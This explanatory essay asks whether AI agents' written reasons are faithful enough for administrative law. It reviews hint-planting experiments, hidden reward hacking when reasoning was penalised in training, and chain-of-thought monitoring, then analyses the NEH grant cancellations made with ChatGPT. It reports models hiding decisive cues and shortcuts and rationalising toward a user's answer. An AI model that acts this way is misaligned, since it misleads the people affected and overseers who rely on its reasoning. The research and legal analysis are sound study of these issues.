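The invented test on the woman's claim took 400 reruns to show that the fraud score had probably led the agent to disbelieve her. The reruns would have been unnecessary if the agent had written "her fraud score is high, so I doubt what she says about her sister" before refusing. A reviewer therefore wants to know how often a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. Researchers have measured this since 2023, mostly by planting something in the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

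### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily discover all the causes of a model's answer, so they create one. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with one line added, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the added line probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the line.

A benefits office could test its agent in the same way. Suppose it takes 1,000 old claims that the agent approved and adds a note from a colleague to each file: "I'd refuse this one." The note gives no reason and has no legal weight. The agent now refuses 300 of the claims and gives the note as a reason in 75 of those refusals.

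That looks like a faithfulness rate of 75 out of 300, or 25 per cent. But an agent's answers vary between runs, so the note may not have caused some of these refusals. The office reruns the original 1,000 files without the note and gets 50 refusals. This suggests that the note caused about 250 of the 300, so the better estimate is 75 out of 250, or 30 per cent. In the other 175 or so cases, the note changed the result but the explanation gave a different reason.

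The result also depends on what counts as admitting the influence. An agent might write, "A colleague suggests refusing, but I have reached my own view." This mentions the note but denies that it mattered, and a careless grader would count it as faithful.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning instead of the input. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the office changed "the statements show no payment from her sister" to "the statements show a payment of 2,000 from her sister", the agent ought to reconsider. If it still refused, the original sentence probably had little effect on the decision.

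### Exam questions and job applicants

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, or told them which answer the user favoured. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. Those models are long obsolete and lacked the training in extended reasoning that later models received.

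Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the explanation mentioned the hint an average of 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Claude's explanations were longer when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

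In a more worrying experiment from the same paper, Anthropic trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases. Some wrote elaborate arguments for why the wrong answer was right.

Other tests give different figures, even for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 mentioned the cues that influenced it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But Chua and Evans tested only hints about what the user believed, as *Lie to Me* points out. All these percentages depend on the question, the hint and the grader, so none of them is a general measure of a model's honesty.

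Planted hints may also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of opposite questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. It looked for models that answered "yes" to both and gave a different argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned first. This test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. It would miss an agent that consistently distrusted people with high fraud scores but gave other reasons for its decisions.

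In 2025, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, suggested that the results vary so much because some hints are simpler than others. A model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is B", without writing anything about it. When the researchers made the hints complicated enough that the model had to work through them in writing, the chain of thought nearly always showed the model using them.

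This is only partly reassuring for the benefits office. Working out whether a year of cash deposits adds up to 2,000 takes several steps, so the agent's reasoning would probably show them. But a fraud score of 87 is as easy to use as "the answer is B", so the agent might rely on it without mentioning it, even though it is the factor the woman most needs to hear about.

Most of these experiments use exam questions, but hiring is closer to a benefit claim because the model judges a person from a file. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that were identical except for details suggesting the applicant's race and sex. When the instructions included realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, and the models favoured Black and female applicants. The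 models' written reasoning discussed skills and experience and gave no sign of the difference, so a rejected applicant who read it would have had no reason to suspect bias.

The letter a claimant receives may be even less informative than the model's internal reasoning text. *Lie to Me* cites research suggesting that this reasoning can be more faithful than the visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies openly available models whose thinking and final answers diverge. An office that saves only the letter may therefore lose better evidence of what drove the decision.

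### How a model adds 36 and 59

Experiments with hints examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) instead traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others as the model answered.

The model used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, somewhere in the nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

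The model had learned to do sums and had separately learned to explain them, and its explanation matched what people write about addition. The explanation is a good justification, because carrying the 1 does prove that the answer is 95, but it is false as an account of what the model did. Someone refused a benefit doesn't need to know how the agent adds up her savings, as long as the total is right, so this example matters less to a court than it may seem.

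A more important example from the same research involved a calculation that the model could not do unaided, multiplying a difficult cosine by 5. The researchers told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like an independent calculation, in which the cosine came to about 0.8, but internally it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a number that would fit. An agent that has seen a high fraud score might similarly decide that the bank statements are "inconclusive" because that finding leads to a refusal. Its chain of thought would come before the verdict, as a court would want, but would still be a rationalization.

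### When training rewards the right words

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on how the model's reasoning looks, training can make that reasoning less informative.

Suppose the benefits office has lawyers grade its agent's reasoning. They give low marks to "her fraud score is 87, so I doubt her" and high marks to a careful paragraph about bank statements. The agent can earn a high mark either by ignoring the fraud score or by using it without mentioning it, and the grade doesn't distinguish between the two. Not mentioning the score may be the smaller change, because the agent can keep deciding claims exactly as before.

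*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good score without properly doing the task. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

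If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer included in the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The experiment was small, and the model never went into a product. But OpenAI had reported much the same effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

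Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor as a by-product. In Anthropic's hint study, such training raised faithfulness at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

Developers might also train models directly to produce informative reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output, measured as mutual information. No grader judges whether the reasoning looks acceptable, so the model isn't rewarded for making it look that way. The method improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training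 had compressed it and in another because the model had been trained against a monitor.

The method is promising, but it does not quite give a court what it wants, because a stated reason can predict the outcome very well without being the real reason. For example, "The savings are over the limit" predicts a refusal very well, even if a fraud score produced the refusal.

Written reasoning may also become less useful without anyone training it to look good. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measured how well models can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far they can control what their reasoning contains (controllability). Both abilities make a model harder to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more without written reasoning, as could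 models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability.

OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. That would make METR's experiment less reassuring. The agent's reasoning shows how it added up a year of deposits only because it needs to write the steps down, and a later model may not need to.

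The findings on how well models can control their reasoning are less settled. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at it and got worse with more training after the initial stage. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at it, but nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out. A benefits office could easily buy a model with a weakness that nobody has measured.

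*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### People are not much better

Officials do not always know why they decided as they did either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the knit or feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied it had any effect.

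Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain a choice often rely on an everyday theory, such as one about what makes stockings attractive, instead of looking inward. In several of their experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. A model that explains its addition the way people usually explain addition is doing something very similar.

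Critics accepted that people can be wrong about their reasons but thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers, so a shopper who chose once could not have seen it. They thought psychologists should ask when people know their reasons, not whether they ever do. Newell and Shanks (2014) added that position may have worked by changing which pair a shopper liked. "I preferred the feel of this one" could then be a true report of the immediate reason, though it would leave out the effect of position on that preference.

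Ericsson and Simon (1980) found in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud while doing a task can report fairly reliably what they are attending to, but do worse when asked afterwards why they did something. This evidence supports the rule against late reasons, and is also a reason to prefer an agent's chain of thought to an answer it gives a month later. The comparison between people and AI agents is limited, because training can change what a model writes while it works, as Google found.

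It would be unreasonable to require an AI agent to report every influence on its decisions, since no official could do so. Courts do not ask this of officials, and since *Morgan* they have rarely asked what an official was thinking at all. But there are reasons to hold an agent's explanations to a higher standard of reliability than a shopper's. An office can run its agent through the same choice 100 times and vary the order of the information, which no one could do with a shopper choosing stockings. The agent's habits also affect every claimant, whereas one official's dislike of high fraud scores affects only the people whose files reach her desk.

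It would be fairer to require the explanation to include anything that the office's own tests show can reverse the result, if the claimant could dispute it. The agent would then have to mention a shared phone number, but would not have to explain how it adds 36 and 59.

### Could step-by-step prompting satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act?

Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* asks whether agencies could meet the Act's demands by telling a model to think step by step. A user can also give the model a worked example, or tell it to break the problem into smaller ones and solve the easiest first.

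Ping derives three requirements from the Act and the case law. The decision must fit the evidence and be no more biased than a human's. The explanation must be detailed enough that a person or another model could, at least in theory, reproduce the result. The explanation must also match the process the model actually followed, because under *Chenery* agencies cannot justify decisions afterwards.

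Prompting helps most with the demand for detail. An agent that lists the balance, the disputed 2,000, the name on the account and the missing payments gives the woman something to check. Prompting helps less with accuracy. Ping reports that step-by-step prompts reduced invented facts in early studies, but could also make models favour a conclusion they had already reached, or change course at the last moment. The prompts raised the model's confidence at each step, which hid some of the usual signs of an invented fact. An official may trust the result too much because it comes with a plausible explanation.

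Reproducing a decision from its stated reasons is also weaker evidence than it sounds that those reasons drove it. If an official reads the agent's letter, applies the savings rule and also refuses the claim, this shows that the reasons support a refusal, but not that they led the agent to refuse. The best of the three letters would pass this test even if the fraud score had decided the claim.

The experiments support Ping's doubts about the third demand. A model that mentions a decisive hint only a quarter of the time does not reliably describe its own process, and telling it to think step by step does not change that. Some of the specific faults Ping lists may have faded, since current models mostly reason at length without being prompted to, but models still omit factors that drove their decisions.

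However, Ping overstates how strict *Chenery* is. The Supreme Court asked which grounds the SEC had relied on in its order, not what had caused the commissioners to find those grounds convincing. If an agent wrote its reasons before the verdict and the office sent them with its decision, they would normally be on time under *Chenery*, even if they didn't report what drove the verdict. The woman would have to argue that they were a pretext, which is harder to prove than lateness.

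Ping concludes that chain of thought probably will not solve the problem, but that asking whether a tool can meet the Act's standards is a useful first test for an agency. That seems right, provided the agency tests the explanations rather than just reading them.

### Checks a reviewer could run

The most direct check is to change the input and compare both the results and the explanations. The earlier table of reruns compares only the results of changing the fraud score, so a reviewer should also compare the letters. If lowering the score usually turns a refusal into an approval, but none of the refusal letters mention the score, the letters are misleading even if everything else in them is accurate.

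This check can prove that a particular factor matters to a particular version of the agent, but only if someone thought to test that factor. It can also mislead if the altered file is unrealistic. Deleting the sister from the claim form but leaving her name on the bank statements creates an inconsistency that the real claim did not contain, and the agent may be responding to that.

Someone who cannot run the agent could compare similar claims in the office's files. Suppose 200 past claimants with high fraud scores said that some of their savings belonged to a relative, and the agent refused 150 of them. It refused only 40 of another 200 who said the same but had low scores. The agent's letters to both groups mention only savings. The woman's lawyer could find this difference without the supplier's help. It would be a strong reason to investigate but not proof, because people with high scores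 may also have sent weaker evidence. The lawyer would need to compare claims with similar bank statements and supporting letters.

Comparing files can reveal unexpected patterns that planned experiments miss, such as a higher refusal rate among people who submitted their statements as photographs. A reviewer can also ask the agent opposite questions on separate occasions, such as whether the evidence shows that the 2,000 belongs to the woman and whether it shows that the money belongs to her sister. If the agent confidently answers "yes" both times, the office should not rely on its reasons for either answer.

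The third possibility is to look inside the model. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a piece of information, such as a high fraud score, from a model's internal numbers. If the probe detects the score while the agent is assessing the sister's story, the information was available to the agent. But the agent may not have used it, just as an official may remember a claimant's accent without letting it affect the decision. To show that the score mattered, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the decision changes too. In their hiring study, Karvonen and Marks removed the internal traces of race and sex from models they had full access to, and the differences between groups nearly disappeared.

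Few benefits offices could do this, because most suppliers of leading models do not give customers access to the internal numbers. The methods also have limits. Anthropic said of its work in 2025 that even for short prompts it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A benefit file can run to many pages. Caputo hopes such methods may eventually let courts verify the substance of decisions in ways that were never possible with human officials, but treats this as speculative.

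An office with thousands of claims might want a second model to read the agent's reasoning and flag suspicious cases. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores such a model by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it clears. A model that flags 80 per cent of the refusals driven by fraud scores and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A model that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the good ones.

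The paper found that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for the score, along with a way to reduce the effect of random variation. An office would still have to build tests from its own claims, because a reader that spots cheating in programming tasks may not notice unfair treatment of people who look after a relative's cash.

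The office should also keep the results of these checks out of the agent's training. If it penalises the agent whenever the reader flags its reasoning, it repeats Google's accident, and the flags may stop while the fraud score still decides claims. When the reader finds a problem, the office can remove the score from the file, change the rule or send those claims to an official. It should then run the altered claims again, because fewer flags would not prove that the agent has changed how it decides.

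## A test case: humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

In early April 2025, US government officials used ChatGPT to help them cancel more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on the cancellations on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which she had combined with a similar lawsuit by the Authors Guild, a writers' association. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* calls them the largest mass termination of grants since Congress created the agency in 1965.

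NEH normally takes a long time to award a grant. Panels of experts review each application, a council that includes 26 private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chairman decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and in the examples he recalled, the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

### How two officials chose the grants

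In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or "N/A". On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the cost-cutting DOGE Service met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or awarded grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

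Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also told it to begin with "Yes." or "No.", "followed by a brief explanation", and to "respond factually in less than 120 characters". He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

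The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise decaying recordings of Boston Pops concerts. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because preserving recordings "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage". Another grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT wrote "Yes", summarised the project in a sentence that exceeded the 120-character limit, and added "#DEI" without explaining the connection. It also answered "Yes" for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

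Fox copied these answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the list to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he emailed Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, mostly for archives such as the papers of George Washington.

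Fox sent the termination letters from an email account outside NEH, with McDonald's typed signature added by DOGE staff. One version said that the recipient's grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and materially failed to comply with its terms. It also cited the President's agenda, an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy, and the government's fiscal priorities. It did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the recipient's project.

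### The fight over the record

The government filed 27 documents as the administrative record, all of them from NEH. They did not show who had chosen the grants to cancel or what criteria they had used, and contained nothing about keyword searches or ChatGPT. On 18 December 2025 McMahon held that this was not the "whole record". Without the reasoning and materials from the time, she could not tell whether the agency had examined the relevant data, as *State Farm* requires, or whether its lawyers were offering reasons it had never relied on.

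According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the missing material included a shared spreadsheet that officials at different agencies had used for the review and the attachments to emails about the final approvals. McMahon also held that the record had to include files from DOGE and the General Services Administration, which formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh, because people outside NEH had helped make the decision.

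Four days later, in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2025) ordered the government to search the files of everyone who had contributed to the decision, including texts sent on "any messaging application whatsoever". She also ordered it to produce Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson for questioning under oath. Courts rarely allow such questioning, but here the record contained no explanation from when the decision was made.

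The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. It withheld 96 others as privileged, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that McMahon ordered it to hand those over too. She could not recover messages that officials had sent on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. She declined to penalise the government for the loss, because the challengers had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

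Comparing McMahon's two rulings shows how much the new documents mattered, because she made the first without them. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) temporarily suspended the cancellations. She thought then that the challengers would probably win on free speech, but not on their claim that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. In 2026 they won on both, and also on equal protection, a claim they added after seeing the documents. So the government's stance on DEI was clear enough from the start, but the court needed the fuller record to establish who had made the decisions and how.

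### What the judgment decided

McMahon ruled for the challengers on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because the government had withdrawn funding from private speech it associated with DEI or the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because Fox and Cavanaugh had sorted grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. And DOGE had acted without authority from Congress, which had given power over grants to NEH's chairman.

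The judge did not decide the challengers' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, since she could give them the same remedy on the other grounds. There was also doubt about whether her court could hear that claim. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had suggested that some Administrative Procedure Act challenges to grant cancellations belong in the court that hears contract claims against the government. The Authors Guild's lawyers conceded that these orders appeared to rule out its claims under the Act, though they reserved the point for an appeal. The Authors Guild (2026) therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that the court had found for its side "on every count".

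McMahon used the law on reasons in December to get the documents, then applied the Constitution and NEH's own statute to what they showed. The legal basis matters in practice because an agency that loses for giving bad reasons can usually try again with better ones, as the SEC did after *Chenery I*. McMahon instead ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and permanently barred it from cancelling the same grants on the same or similar grounds, however well it explains itself. NEH may still act against a grant on lawful, individual grounds, and she did not order it to pay any money immediately.

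The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

### Blaming ChatGPT

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it."

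McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked it, written the prompt, set the criterion and then used the answers to justify cancelling the grants. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She held that AI-generated classifications count as the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in its official actions.

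This correctly answers the excuse, but it covers only half of what administrative law means by adoption. By adopting ChatGPT's reasons, Fox and Cavanaugh made the government responsible for them. They could not make those reasons the reasons of the official whom Congress had authorised to decide.

### The letters and the rationales as explanations

Because McMahon left the arbitrary-and-capricious claim open, nobody knows how she would have judged the explanations themselves. They would probably have failed every requirement.

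A judge could have found the letter inadequate from its text alone. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft. The grant period was due to begin on 1 May 2025, and NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. The government cancelled the grant on 3 April. If her letter used the standard wording, it told her, nearly a month before the work was due to start, that her grant materially failed to comply with its terms. She could not have disputed this, because the letter did not identify which term she had allegedly broken.

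The ChatGPT rationales were more specific, so a recipient could have argued with them. The Boston Symphony Orchestra, for example, might have challenged the supposed link between Sousa marches and diversity. But a court applying *State Farm* would probably have found many of them too implausible to accept. McDonald, who ran the agency, agreed under questioning that several of the rationales made no sense.

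The record did not support the letter either. McMahon found that none of the government's cancellations was based on a finding that the recipient had broken the rules, so the claim of non-compliance was unfounded. The applications could have shown what each project was about, but Fox and Cavanaugh relied on a few lines in a spreadsheet.

The rationales meet the timing requirement in a narrow sense, because Fox had them before he sent the letters. But the prompt made ChatGPT give its verdict before its reasons. Fox also testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, which is closer to asking for a justification than asking whether the grant related to DEI. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what he wanted and supplied it. That may partly explain its answers, though it did answer "No" for some grants.

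The government later gave other reasons in court, defending the cancellations as a way of rewarding merit, ending preferential treatment and reducing waste. McMahon found no evidence that merit or preferential treatment had played any meaningful role, since nobody had compared the projects' quality or identified a better applicant who had lost out. McDonald also testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon rejected this because he had told Fox the opposite in an email.

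That email also shows that McDonald had not adopted the rationales as his own. He had objected to some of them, did not know where they came from, and could not explain why some grants had survived while others had not. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". If McDonald had gone through the list, struck out the concerts and the plastics, and signed the rest because he agreed with it, the claim that DOGE had usurped his power would have been much weaker, though the free speech claim would have been just as strong.

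It is not clear that the letters were pretextual. Their claim of non-compliance was false, but their reference to the President's agenda was true, if vague, and the government hardly hid its objection to DEI. In May 2025 DOGE announced on X that NEH grants would now go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", and the government's lawyers later accepted that officials had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI. McMahon cited the census case to explain why she needed the fuller record, but she did not rest her judgment on pretext. The letters are better described as evasive, because they left out what each recipient needed to know, namely whether her project had been marked as DEI and why.

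Unlike the letters and DOGE's public statements, the prompt showed that a grant needed only to "relate at all" to an undefined idea, and that ChatGPT wrote the rationale from only a short description. Someone reading the spreadsheet without the prompt would naturally have assumed that an official had looked at each project. McDonald had the spreadsheet and did not realise that a chatbot had written part of it.

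The rationales are weaker evidence than McMahon suggests. She wrote that in hundreds of cases they make clear that ChatGPT answered "Yes" solely because a project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. But the experiments on faithfulness are a reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof of what drove its answer. She draws a more persuasive comparison elsewhere. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas, with the rationale that the second "focuses on veterans". The two projects also differed in other ways, so a cleaner test would be to resubmit the first description many times with only the words "Chinese American" removed.

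Her conclusion does not depend on how ChatGPT works, because Fox could be asked for his reasons. He testified that he agreed the Colfax documentary was DEI, since it was "focused on a singular race". His own list of search terms used the same categories.

### If an agent had cancelled the grants

ChatGPT was a tool in this case, answering one question at a time while people chose the question, compiled the list and sent the letters. Its answers did not decide the outcome for every grant, since the government cancelled several hundred without marking them as DEI. If Fox had given the same question to an intern and copied down the answers, McMahon would very likely have reached the same result. The case therefore cannot show how a court would treat a decision that no official had looked at.

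Suppose instead that someone had connected an AI agent to NEH's files and told it to cancel any grant that conflicted with the President's priorities. The agent reads the descriptions, selects 1,400 grants, and writes and sends the letters in McDonald's name.

The government still could not blame the software. McMahon relied partly on the fact that officials had adopted ChatGPT's answers, and in this version officials would not adopt them individually. But the government would have chosen the agent and given it the instruction. If the government could escape responsibility by removing the last human from the process, it would have a strong reason to remove that person.

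The ruling on DOGE's authority would depend on who had set up the agent. If Fox had done it against McDonald's wishes, the ruling would be the same. If McDonald had done it himself, he would have been using his own power, and the challengers would have to argue that he could not hand the choice of grants to software. That would be harder to win as a claim that officials lacked authority, because, as McMahon noted, courts reserve such claims for officials who plainly exceed their powers. The arbitrary-and-capricious claim would fit much better, if a court was willing to hear it.

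The equal protection claim would be harder to prove, though the law would change less. Courts apply their strictest test whenever the government sorts people by race, whatever its motive, so an agent that did this would cause the same violation. But there would be no list of search terms written by an official, and no official like Fox to explain what he meant by them. The challengers would need the agent's instructions and logs, or permission to test it. The free speech claim could become harder too. If McDonald had told the agent only to cut spending by a third, it might have picked mostly projects about minorities without any official disliking anyone's viewpoint. The challengers would then have to persuade the court to treat the agent's method of selection as the government's reason.

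The record order would therefore matter even more. Fox happened to leave his prompt and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, where the lawyers found them. An agent's intermediate steps may survive only if someone has arranged to save them, and even a thorough search of officials' emails would not recover them.

Letters written by an agent would also look more respectable. Recipients of the real letters could see at once that nobody had written about their projects. An agent could easily have sent Kadetsky a page about temple thefts and the antiquities trade, plausibly explaining why her book no longer suited the agency's priorities. She might have thought it came from a careful review, and so might a judge with 27 documents.

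An agent could also have done the job much better than Fox did. It could have read every application, worked from a written definition of DEI, set out its findings before each verdict and sent the doubtful cases to McDonald. The letters might have been specific, prompt and true. Cancelling a grant because of its viewpoint would still have violated the First Amendment, and a letter that gave the real reason would have made the violation easier to prove.

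## Whether the court standard should apply to AI agents

Judge McMahon could order the government to produce its files on the humanities grants because public officials had cancelled them. Many AI agents will work for companies that no such court supervises, and some will decide with no official for lawyers to question. The case for holding these agents to the courts' standard rests on four premises:

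1. Giving reasons is useful. It lets others review a decision, makes the decision-maker more careful, tells people what to expect next time, makes someone answer for the outcome, and shows respect for the person affected.
2. An AI agent with discretion over other people creates the same needs.
3. AI agents can meet the standard.
4. The standard works better than the alternatives.

Each premise is true of only some agents and decisions, so the standard should not require the same of all of them.

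### What reasons do when a machine decides

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) accepts that reasons matter in law but argues that most of their value depends on a human decision-maker. An official who knows she must justify a refusal slows down and considers how colleagues and judges will see her decision. A machine-learning model has no reputation to protect. In the systems the paper discusses, a separate method usually produces the explanation after the model has made its prediction, so the need to explain cannot improve the prediction.

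They also doubt that such explanations help people challenge decisions. A SHAP chart gives an engineer a clue about where to look, but most applicants could not understand it, and a lender that expects a dispute has an incentive to be vague. They are not sure that a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity, either.

They think machine-written explanations do serve one purpose well, strengthening the decision-maker's authority, and this worries them. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request if it came with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of research on explanations, which found that work on persuading users or raising their trust had grown sharply, while work on showing how a system operates had levelled off or declined. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

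This argument fits the prediction models of 2023 better than it fits current agents. An agent that sets out its findings before its verdict can still revise its conclusion, which is a kind of care, though not one driven by fear of embarrassment. A language model can also explain a refusal in words the woman understands. But this makes the worry about authority more serious, because the letter she receives will read well whether or not its explanation is true.

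A duty to give reasons can also push the people who run the agent to be careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention these people only briefly and suspect the effect is small. But if the benefits office had to tell claimants that a shared phone number had counted against them, an official would have to defend the practice and might decide to drop it.

They also think that a machine's explanation cannot guide future conduct, since nothing commits the machine to it. The office can make that commitment itself by treating the letters as its own and checking new refusals against old ones. If the office said in a letter last month that it accepted a signed statement from a relative, it should accept one this month too.

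Officials do not always treat people with respect. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, an article mainly about American law, notes that a claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her hurriedly and perhaps dislikes her. Some people might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. That is plausible, but it concerns who hears the claim, not whether anyone explains the result. The woman said that 2,000 belonged to her sister, and an office that takes her seriously will respond to that, whatever software it uses to write the letter.

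### Public power and private companies

Administrative law imposes its duties on public bodies because they exercise public power. On Stack's account of *Chenery*, an agency must explain itself because the legislature gave it power on that condition. An insurance company has no such delegated power. Its customers signed a contract and can, in theory, go elsewhere if they dislike how it treats them.

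Public power cannot be the only ground for requiring reasons, however, because some private decision-makers, such as lenders, already owe them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add the example of doctors, who must explain a procedure before a patient can give informed consent. Asking what purpose the reasons would serve is a better way to decide whether the duty should extend to a private agent.

A private insurer's customer can need reasons much as the benefit claimant does. If a man's kitchen floods and his insurer's AI agent refuses the claim because the leak was "gradual", he needs to know why the agent thought so in order to decide whether to pay a plumber for a report. He chose this insurer, but he can't switch to another to cover damage that has already happened.

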